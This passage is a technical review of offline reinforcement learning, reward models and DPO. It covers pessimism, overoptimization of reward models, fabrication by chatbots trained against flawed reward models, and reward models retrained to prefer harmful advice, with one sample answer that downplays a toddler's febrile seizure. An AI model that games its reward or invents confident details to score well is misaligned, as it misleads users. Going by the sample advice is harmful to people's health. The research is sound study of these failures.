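PSPI gave similar results on these Hopper data. The decision transformer scored between 62 and 64 with every reward, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximize reward. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with every reward set to zero, but the removal of the steps in which the robot fell over is enough to explain the drop. Li and colleagues removed those steps for the wrong-reward runs, and without them CQL scored only 2.1 even with the true reward.

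The true reward also had a small influence on the wrong-reward results. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of most algorithms and kept the one that performed best under the true reward. This selection alone can't explain a jump from 44 to 94, but it requires knowing the true reward.

### How pessimism became a rule

A small grid example shows where the good behavior comes from. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The log has 100 identical recordings of the agent reaching the key and 400 identical recordings of it touching the lava. Recordings end when the agent touches lava. The others run for all 20 steps, with the agent staying at the key once it gets there.

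Cloning copies the most common route and goes into the lava. Li and colleagues compared it with PEVI, an algorithm that uses the count-based penalty and gives the lowest possible value to anything missing from the log. PEVI reached the key by the best route with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. The lava recordings stop early, so touching the lava leads to a state with no recorded next step, which PEVI gives a very low value. Only the route to the key has data for all 20 steps, so the agent takes it whatever rewards the log contains.

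Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c_\mu) \leq 0.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the logged reward, whether or not it is correct, and $c_\mu$ is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data's support and 0 for any pair inside it. The problem has the same form as those in constraint inference, but the data's support determines the constraint.

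The proof considers all reward functions that agree with the data on recorded behavior and differ elsewhere. Under every one of these reward functions, a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. One of them heavily penalizes leaving the data, so a learner can do well under it only if it almost never leaves. The proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not CQL or IQL.

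This constraint applies to the whole trip. A behavioral clone in the grid takes a recorded action at every step until it reaches the lava, where the data contains no actions. A pessimistic learner avoids the lava because it accounts for states with no data when it plans ahead.

Staying within the data leads to good behavior only if the data are favorable. Li and colleagues call data *positively biased* if, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, every policy that approximately solves the problem of maximizing that reward while staying within the data also does well under the true reward. Recordings of the best possible policy meet this condition, since the only way to stay within them is to do what that policy does. Recordings that end when something goes wrong can also meet it. For example, recordings of the robot Hopper stop when it falls, and in the medium dataset, a recording's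 score is almost proportional to its length. To stay within the data for 1,000 steps, the robot has to keep hopping forward.

Every HalfCheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps, whether the behavior is good or bad, so staying within the data doesn't favor good behavior. The medium-expert data contain many ways to last that long, and ATAC's score on them falls from 91.5 with the true reward to between 41 and 46 with the wrong rewards.

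Wider coverage can therefore make a wrong reward more damaging, because more varied data contain more bad behavior that a wrong reward can select, as well as better behavior to find. On Hopper, when the training data change from medium to medium-replay, ATAC's score rises from 84.8 to 101.5 with the true reward but falls from 91.5 to 48.1 with the reversed reward. This fits the theory, although the two datasets also differ in quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

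Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks for a robot arm. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as cloning. On the peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded 58 percent of the time, and ATAC succeeded 92 percent of the time with the reversed reward. The data were favorable partly because Li and colleagues had changed the tasks to end, with a special marker, when the arm succeeded. Without that change, successful and failed recordings would have had the same length.

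Designers can use this effect to keep a system away from danger. In another test, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, though just barely on one of them. The best specialized method for each task did so on seven. To keep the drone out of the playground, designers could delete every recording in which it crosses the lawn.

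### When the data defeat the right reward

The same constraint can make a correct reward useless. Suppose the recorder's battery dies halfway through every walk on the path, and the only complete recordings show a courier cutting across the lawn. The designers give the drone the right reward, including a penalty of 10,000 minutes for flying through the playground. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about the path beyond the point where the recordings end. If the value it assumes there is below −10,006 minutes, the drone flies across the playground.

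Li and colleagues warn that offline learners can pick up social biases from their data in the same way, and that changing the rewards won't easily correct them. For example, if the data contains no loans to a certain group of applicants, a pessimistic learner will avoid lending to them even if its reward depends only on repayments.

The theorem about good behavior also assumes that the data cover the best policy. The drone's best policy is to fly over the roof, which the data don't cover, so the theorem doesn't apply.

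### What caution costs

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, and that its loss depends on how uncertain it is about the best option. If the drone ranks routes by the low end of a confidence interval, it loses at most the width of the best route's interval. That width might be a minute for a route with hundreds of recorded trips. For the roof, the interval spans every possible value, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the loss.

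Pessimism can also lower the values of recorded actions more than necessary. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with a simpler version without the term that raises the values of recorded actions. On one Hopper dataset, CQL underestimated its policy's value by 43, while the simpler version underestimated its own policy's value by 151. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a related problem in CODAC, an algorithm that estimates the full distribution of possible returns. CODAC's penalty lowers the whole distribution uniformly.

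Treating a good untried action as bad can make a system less reliable as well as slower. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its graphical interface, constructs an example with three actions. One is in the demonstration, another works equally well, and the third fails. An agent first chooses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so it succeeds 90 percent of the time. After training that credits only the demonstrated action, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The agent now matches the demonstration twice as often but succeeds only half the time.

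A learner that avoids unfamiliar states also gets little practice at leaving them. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024), researchers disturbed the movements of simulated legged robots. When they chose the disturbances to do as much harm as possible, controllers trained offline with methods such as BCQ and IQL lost more reward than those trained through practice. One offline-trained robot's average reward fell below zero. The paper attributes this to the offline learners' limited experience.

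### Trying the roof once

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that pessimism is the wrong goal if a system will keep learning after its release. If offline training pushes a good action's probability close to zero, the system may never try that action, so the mistake may never be corrected. Further reinforcement learning doesn't reliably solve this, because it may mainly reweight behavior the system already shows.

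The paper recommends training policies that remember what has happened since deployment, keep some probability on uncertain actions, and switch to other actions when those fail. In one Bayesian approach, the learner considers many environments that fit the logged data but differ outside it, and looks for a policy that does well on average across them. Such a policy can try an uncertain action early and use the result to decide what to do next.

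Suppose the drone assigns equal probability to the roof route taking 2 minutes and to it taking 22 because of turbulence. The average is 12 minutes, so a drone that has to choose one route forever takes the 10-minute path. A drone with 100 trips to make can fly over the roof once and then keep the faster route. The first flight takes two minutes longer than the path on average, but there is a 50% chance that the roof route is faster and saves eight minutes on each of the other 99 trips. The expected total saving over the 100 trips is therefore 394 minutes.

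The same reasoning doesn't justify trying the lawn. Over 100 trips, crossing it could save at most 400 minutes, while a single flight through the playground may do as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes. Trying it would make sense only if the drone were already about 96 percent sure that nobody objected. The paper argues that adaptive policies can still avoid serious risks, but it is a position paper and doesn't test this. To explore safely, the drone also needs information about how bad each route's worst outcome could be, which a log of walks along the path doesn't contain.

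## How reward models score answers unlike those people compared

Offline reinforcement learning needs a log with a reward for every step. Nobody has such a log for most of what people want from a chatbot, so developers use a reward model's scores instead. People can compare only a tiny share of the answers a chatbot could give, but the reward model must be able to score any of them.

### A number for any text

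A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y),$$

where $h$ is a list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the answer, and $w$ is a list of weights. Training adjusts the network to minimize

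$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer people preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but the answers no longer have separate scores. They all share the network's weights, so training on some answers changes the scores of all the others.

Suppose people compared answers of 100 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one because it was more complete. A reward model that learned a weight of 0.01 per word would reasonably predict that a 300-word answer beats a 100-word answer 88 percent of the time. It would also score a 3,000-word answer 27 points above the 300-word one. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people would prefer the 300-word answer about twice in a trillion comparisons, although nobody has read a 3,000-word answer.

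Developers can look for such features by editing answers. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to name features that might explain why one answer outscored another. They add each feature to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and the feature passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. After the language model was trained on the results of such tests, 38 to 48 percent of the features it suggested passed, compared with 35 to 38 percent of those suggested by GPT-4o, a general language model. It is therefore hard to tell which features a reward model's scores depend on, even when developers have the model and can test it.

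### What pretraining leaves behind

The drone's weight for height stayed at its starting value because no recorded route left the ground. A reward model's starting values come from *pretraining*, when the underlying language model learned to predict text. The reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers therefore partly reflect what the language model learned then.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten leading open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one, and each model's vocabulary has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. Two of the models came from the same developer, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first.

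Eight of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words, and in five the effect remained after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary, just above a fragment of computer code. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in answers people rejected as unsafe during the comparisons, so the model gives the word a low score in any context.

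The difference between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used psychologists' lists of words about *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", and *communion*, such as "friends" and "relationships". They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any training on preferences.

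To test whether comparisons can remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Offsetting the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Two public reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities.

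### How optimization finds the errors

Errors in a reward model's scores do harm only when the scores are used to select answers. The simplest way to do this is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose one answer in a thousand is strange in a way that the reward model greatly overrates. With four samples, such an answer turns up only 0.4 percent of the time, so the user usually gets the best of four ordinary answers. With 1,000 samples, such an answer turns up 63 percent of the time, and the user then gets that answer. As $n$ grows, the answers therefore improve at first and then get worse. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because it keeps making high-scoring answers more probable.

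Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and its scores defined true quality. The researchers then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in gold score followed

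$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ how quickly the errors overtake it. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it also held in a later test with up to 60,000. Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance.

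If each score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in score would be a real gain in quality, so quality would not peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must be distributed differently or that something else is also going wrong. Errors concentrated in unusual answers, as in the example above, would explain the fall.

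A low error on the kind of answers people compared doesn't rule this out. If the average error over those answers is $\epsilon$, and one answer makes up a share $q$ of them, its own error can be as large as

$$\frac{\epsilon}{q}.$$

If a reward model's scores are off by an average of $\epsilon = 0.01$ points across the answers people compared, its score for an answer that makes up $q = 1/100{,}000$ of them can be off by as much as $\epsilon/q = 1{,}000$ points. For an answer that never occurs among them, the error has no limit. If a chatbot learns to give such an answer every time, its score is off by the full error every time.

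### Equally accurate, differently wrong

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same data for each of three tasks. The models differed only in their random seeds, five for pretraining and five for the later training. They were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks that used human comparisons. After reinforcement learning moved a summarizing model away from familiar answers, the reward models agreed even less on how to rank its summaries.

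In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed what such differences do to a chatbot. They trained small Qwen and Llama chatbots against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both reward models predicted 79.8 percent of held-out comparisons correctly. The prompts behind those comparisons rarely included a question without an answer, so the researchers tested the chatbots on about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels, and on 300 ordinary factual questions.

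| Chatbot | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama reward model | 98% | 30% |

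The Qwen reward model scored confident made-up answers higher than answers that admitted uncertainty. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up, so the chatbots trained against it made up much less but also stopped answering questions they could have answered. The Llama chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 35 to 2 percent.

Using the average of two larger reward models as true quality, Wang and colleagues calculated how much of each chatbot's gain in score was unfounded:

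$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in true quality}}{\text{gain in the reward model's score}}.$$

The result was between 41 and 66 percent. Longer answers accounted for an estimated 14 to 30 percent of the unfounded part, and formatting for 35 percent when both the chatbot and the reward model were built on Qwen, though the two overlap. True quality leveled off and fell very little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

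More comparisons raise the ceiling, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in true quality for an idealized case:

$$\Delta \leq \sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow, $\sigma_R$ is the spread in quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. When every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from $3.8\sigma_R$ to $5.2\sigma_R$.

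The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's. The best estimate of the quality of an answer nobody compared is then the average, so choosing it gains nothing. Real answers resemble one another, which should help a reward model. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a larger model, the best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ itself fit almost equally well.

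### A thousand pairs of bad advice

Training a reward model on comparisons in one narrow area can reverse its scores in areas the comparisons didn't cover. Researchers first saw a similar effect in language models, which began to behave harmfully in unrelated situations after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code. They call this *emergent misalignment*. Puri and Prakash tested whether it also happens in reward models.

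Puri and Prakash took two leading reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and trained each on 1,000 more pairs of answers to medical questions, with the harmful answer labeled as preferred. In one pair, a two-year-old has had her first seizure during a fever. The sound answer tells the parent to have her examined that day, while the harmful answer says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. They also trained a second version of each reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers to financial questions.

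Before this training, the Llama reward model didn't score the harmful answer higher in any of 799 test pairs from eight areas of advice. Afterwards, the medical version scored the harmful answer higher 86 percent of the time in the seven areas it hadn't trained on, and the financial version did so 97 percent of the time in its seven. These areas included law, sports and home safety. Different language models wrote the training and test pairs, so a single writer's style can't explain the result. Ordinary checks might miss the change, because the two versions lost only about five points on a standard benchmark and still beat the unmodified Qwen reward model.

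As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as better. This version scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5 percent of the test pairs, so most of the reversal came from the harmful content rather than from narrow training itself. The politer answers tended to be vaguer, and the harmful test answers were more reassuring, which may explain the 9.5 percent.

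The same pairs had less effect on the language models from which the reward models were built. The Llama language model gave the harmful answer a higher average log-probability per token in 25 percent of the pairs before training and in 54 to 71 percent afterward, depending on the data and the training method. Both Llama reward models scored the harmful answer higher in more than 87 percent. For Qwen, the figures after training were 30 to 47 percent for the language model and more than 91 percent for the reward models. The two measures aren't quite equivalent, because a reward model's score is read at the end of an answer, while the average log-probability depends on every token.

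The control also helps explain how the reversal happens. Narrow training brings the scores of sound and harmful answers so close together that a very small further change is enough to reverse them. An answer's score is higher when the angle between $h$ and $w$ is smaller. In the original Llama reward model, this angle averaged 78 degrees for sound answers and 93 for harmful ones. Training on politeness shrank that 15-degree difference to about one degree. Training on harmful advice left the harmful answers about one degree closer to $w$ than the sound ones.

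The rules "harmful medical advice is better" and "harmful advice is better" fit the medical pairs equally well. Puri and Prakash cite research on language models in which the broad rule fit the training data better than the narrow one for weight changes of the same size. If reward models work the same way, a few comparisons in one area can unintentionally determine how a model scores answers in many others.

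But the broad rule has limits. On open-ended questions that didn't ask for this kind of advice, the medical version scored the harmful answer higher only 17 percent of the time and the financial version 37 percent. The financial version did so in 90 percent of pairs for a question about a husband but in 3 percent for one about historical figures. Nearly all the results come from single training runs on two reward models from the same developer. Puri and Prakash also didn't train a chatbot against the altered reward models, so they didn't test whether such a chatbot would give harmful advice.

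### Trusting the low end of the range

Pessimism, the usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning, also works for reward models. Without it, a reward model can overrate an answer that people have rarely compared with others. Suppose people have compared answers A and B thousands of times, and A is clearly better. Answer C has appeared in only one comparison, against A. C is really one point worse than A, so it had a 73 percent chance of losing. In the 27 percent of cases where C wins, its best-fitting score is as high as training allows, and a chatbot that maximizes the score gives answer C. The average loss across all cases is 0.27 points, and more comparisons between A and B will not reduce it.

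*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that in one problem with four actions, the policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. A pessimistic policy's loss in the same problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

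The pessimistic learner considers every reward that fits the data reasonably well and judges each policy by its lowest value under any of them. After its single win, C could still plausibly be almost three points worse than A, since an answer that much worse would win 5 percent of the time. The learner therefore chooses A. By the same standard, C would need five wins in a row for the learner to prefer it, because an answer only as good as A would win four in a row 6 percent of the time.

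For answers described by a list of features $\phi$, the pessimistic score for a single prompt is

$$\hat\theta \cdot (\phi - v) \;-\; f\sqrt{(\phi - v)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\phi - v)}.$$

The first part is the fitted score relative to a reference $v$, for which Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common features in the data. The second part is the penalty, in which $\Sigma$ describes how the compared answers differed from each other, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the formula well defined, and $f$ sets how cautious the learner is. The penalty grows fastest in directions where the compared answers hardly differed, so an answer nobody has compared can have a small penalty if its features are familiar.

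This protects against uncertain weights but not against a wrong formula. In the earlier example, a large dataset might narrow the estimated value of each extra word to between 0.008 and 0.012 points. Even at the low end, the 3,000-word answer scores 21.6 points above the 300-word one. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but people surely stop preferring longer answers beyond some length.

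Some newer methods penalize unfamiliarity itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a score of the form

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where $\alpha$ should be small for answers typical of the chatbot and large for atypical ones. That could stop the 3,000-word answer, but it would also count against an atypical answer that happened to be excellent. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, and warns that too much pessimism makes the learner exclude good policies.

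A Bayesian reward model is another option. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by letting each pick the best of up to 405 answers. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the Bradley-Terry picks lowest and the Bayesian model's picks highest.

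### Asking several reward models

Developers can also train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores for each answer are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five models in several ways. One was to subtract the standard deviation from the average, which lowers the score of answers the models disagree about. In one case, a single model gave an off-topic answer a high score, and the ensemble corrected it. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members were pretrained with different random seeds.

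Ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share. If all five models have learned that longer answers are better, they will give the 3,000-word answer similarly high scores, and the penalty for disagreement will be small. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries became too short when training rewarded factual consistency and too long when it rewarded general quality, even with ensembles. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem when several language models judged solutions to math problems. Late in training, the group's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

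### What a missing answer counts as

Of the four readings, indifference is the closest to how a plain reward model works. The model scores an answer by its features and doesn't penalize it for being absent from the comparisons. Suppose people have compared only the path and other ground routes outside the playground, and the model has learned to score faster routes higher. If its weights for height and for the playground are still zero, it ranks the roof first and the lawn second. Ranking the roof first is right, but ranking the lawn above the path is dangerous.

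A pessimistic reward model comes closest to treating undemonstrated behavior as prohibited. If it is cautious enough and uses the path as its reference, it ranks both the roof and the lawn below the path, because the compared routes never differed in height or in whether they crossed the playground. If the comparisons lacked these differences only by chance, more data can correct the omission, as in offline reinforcement learning.

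In the usual procedure, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, people compare answers written by existing language models. A very good answer may be missing from the comparisons because none of those models could write it. Neither a plain reward model nor one that penalizes atypical answers represents this possibility. If a more capable chatbot later writes such an answer, the plain model may or may not score it highly, and the other will lower its score because it is unlike the answers people compared.

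## Where preference fine-tuning moves probability

A language model's probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so training that makes one answer less likely must make others more likely. People compare only a few of these answers, and what happens to the rest depends on the training method. In RLHF, the chatbot writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the recorded comparisons alone. DPO is simpler and takes less computation, and many developers use it. But the chatbot writes no new answers during DPO training, so answers outside the comparisons don't get scored.

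### A loss that depends on one ratio

DPO starts from the RLHF objective. If a policy could take any form, the best one for a reward $r$ and a KL weight $\lambda$ would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda \log Z(x)$, so a chatbot's probabilities imply a reward for every answer. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, in which $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO therefore minimizes

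$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The reference model doesn't change during training, so for any one comparison the loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(y^+)$ to $\pi(y^-)$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and people have compared two of them. The table shows four policies that training could produce with $\lambda = 0.1$. For the RLHF rows, the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.46 points above the rejected one.

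| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Unseen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| DPO, one possible outcome | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.394 |
| DPO, another possible outcome | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 |
| RLHF, unseen answer scored like the rejected one | 0.985 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| RLHF, unseen answer scored like the preferred one | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.331 |

In all four trained policies, the preferred answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same, about 0.49. The loss therefore doesn't favor the first DPO outcome over the second, which almost always gives an answer nobody evaluated. In RLHF, the unseen answer's probability depends on its score. That score may be wrong, and if it were 0.54 points above the preferred answer's, RLHF would also give the unseen answer a 99 percent probability. But developers can inspect the score and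 collect more comparisons to correct it.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when preferred and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

For an answer that appears in neither distribution, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and the formula gives no value.

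DPO changes the probabilities of unseen answers, even though it has no direct signal for them. Pan and colleagues present a theorem that a DPO training step leaves these probabilities unchanged, but their proof treats each answer separately. In a real network, all answers share the same weights, and their probabilities must add up to 1.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Several research groups have found that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Their theoretical analysis covers single-token answers, according to Jian, Yang and colleagues, who study longer answers in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (2025).

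Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which to move the network's weights to make each answer more likely. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\underbrace{\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-}_{\text{preferred}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{g^+ \cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2}_{\text{rejected}}.$$

Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities. The change in the preferred answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's is proportional to $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the ratio of preferred to rejected rises or stays the same. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. For example, if both gradients point the same way and $g^+$ has length 1 and $g^-$ length 2, the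 preferred answer's log-probability changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ units and the rejected answer's by $2 - 4 = -2$. The ratio rises although both answers become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other answers.

Jian and colleagues argue that much of the lost probability goes to whichever answer was already most likely. They tested this by sampling 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model. They chose five correct answers as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO raised the average log-probability of the preferred answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the log-probability of the answer they had left out. A test on one arithmetic question is weak evidence about where probability goes in general.

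In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tracked the combined probability of the two compared answers while training another small Qwen model on 1 percent of a public preference dataset. Under DPO, it gradually fell, which they attribute to the shape of the loss. In the example with three answers, the preferred one can become at most 2.5 times as likely, since its probability starts at 0.4 and can't exceed 1, but the rejected one can become a thousand or a million times less likely. Lowering the rejected answer's probability is therefore the easier way to improve the ratio.

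This was a single run with 100 passes through the data, which exaggerates effects that a normal run might barely show. The run also doesn't show which answers gained probability. Any particular paragraph has a tiny probability, and a model that stops producing one exact wording may now produce an equally good paraphrase.

Cho and colleagues propose replacing $\pi(y^-)$ in the ratio with a mixture of $\pi(y^-)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)$. With an equal mixture, making the rejected answer less likely can at most halve the denominator. For the two DPO outcomes in the table, the new ratios are about 3.0 and 0.05, so the first now has a clearly lower loss. For a single comparison, they prove that the preferred answer keeps at least half its original probability as long as every training step lowers the loss. On an instruction-following test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with this method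 and 72.7 with DPO, again with one run each.

### How much the reference model has to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with RLHF by which answers each requires the reference model to be able to give. In its analysis, the reference model generates the answers that people compare. *Global coverage* means that no policy can make any answer more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. It holds if the reference model gives every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C$.

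DPO provably has no performance guarantee without global coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the reference model never gives the third. DPO learns rewards for the other two that are each only 0.01 too low. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability of each is then $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ times what it should be. The missing 9.5 percent goes to the third answer, and the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite.

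Language models give every answer some probability, so $C$ is finite but can be enormous. In Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO, the bound on the loss is proportional to $C$ times the typical error in the learned rewards. If the rarest answer has probability one in a billion, $C$ is a billion and the guarantee is useless in practice.

RLHF can do with less coverage because it measures the KL penalty on answers the chatbot itself writes. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the reference model would achieve at least $-R$ with no penalty. The trained policy's average score is at most $R$, so it can't be the better choice if its penalty exceeds $2R$. Therefore

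$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \leq \frac{2R}{\lambda}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 20 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The reference model then needs to cover only the answers that policies within 20 nats of it might give. This is a weaker requirement, but 20 nats still allows a policy to differ greatly from the reference model. For example, a chatbot that always gives the same answer can stay within the limit even if the reference model would give that answer only once in 485 million tries.

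Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on the chatbot's own answers, which don't need labels. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO moved the chatbot 69 nats from the reference model and HyPO moved it 49. With GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO's win rate was 50.5 percent, compared with 44.4 percent for DPO. Full RLHF still did better in earlier tests, and they take this to suggest that coverage doesn't explain its whole advantage.

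### Coverage alone is not enough

In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) doubt that DPO training would produce the policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample. They show that DPO can fail even with perfect coverage and unlimited human comparisons.

Their example has three options, which could be the drone's routes. Let the roof be worth 2, the path 1 and the road 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$:

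$$\pi(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(\text{roof}) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi(\text{road}) = \frac{1}{Z}.$$

At the start, $\theta = 0$ and every route has a probability of one third. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the path and the road. People usually prefer the path, so DPO raises $\theta$ to make the path more likely than the road. This also makes the roof, the best route, less likely. At $\theta = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.51 for the path, 0.19 for the roof and 0.31 for the road, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.88. If most comparisons had been between the path and the roof, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and the average reward would have risen.

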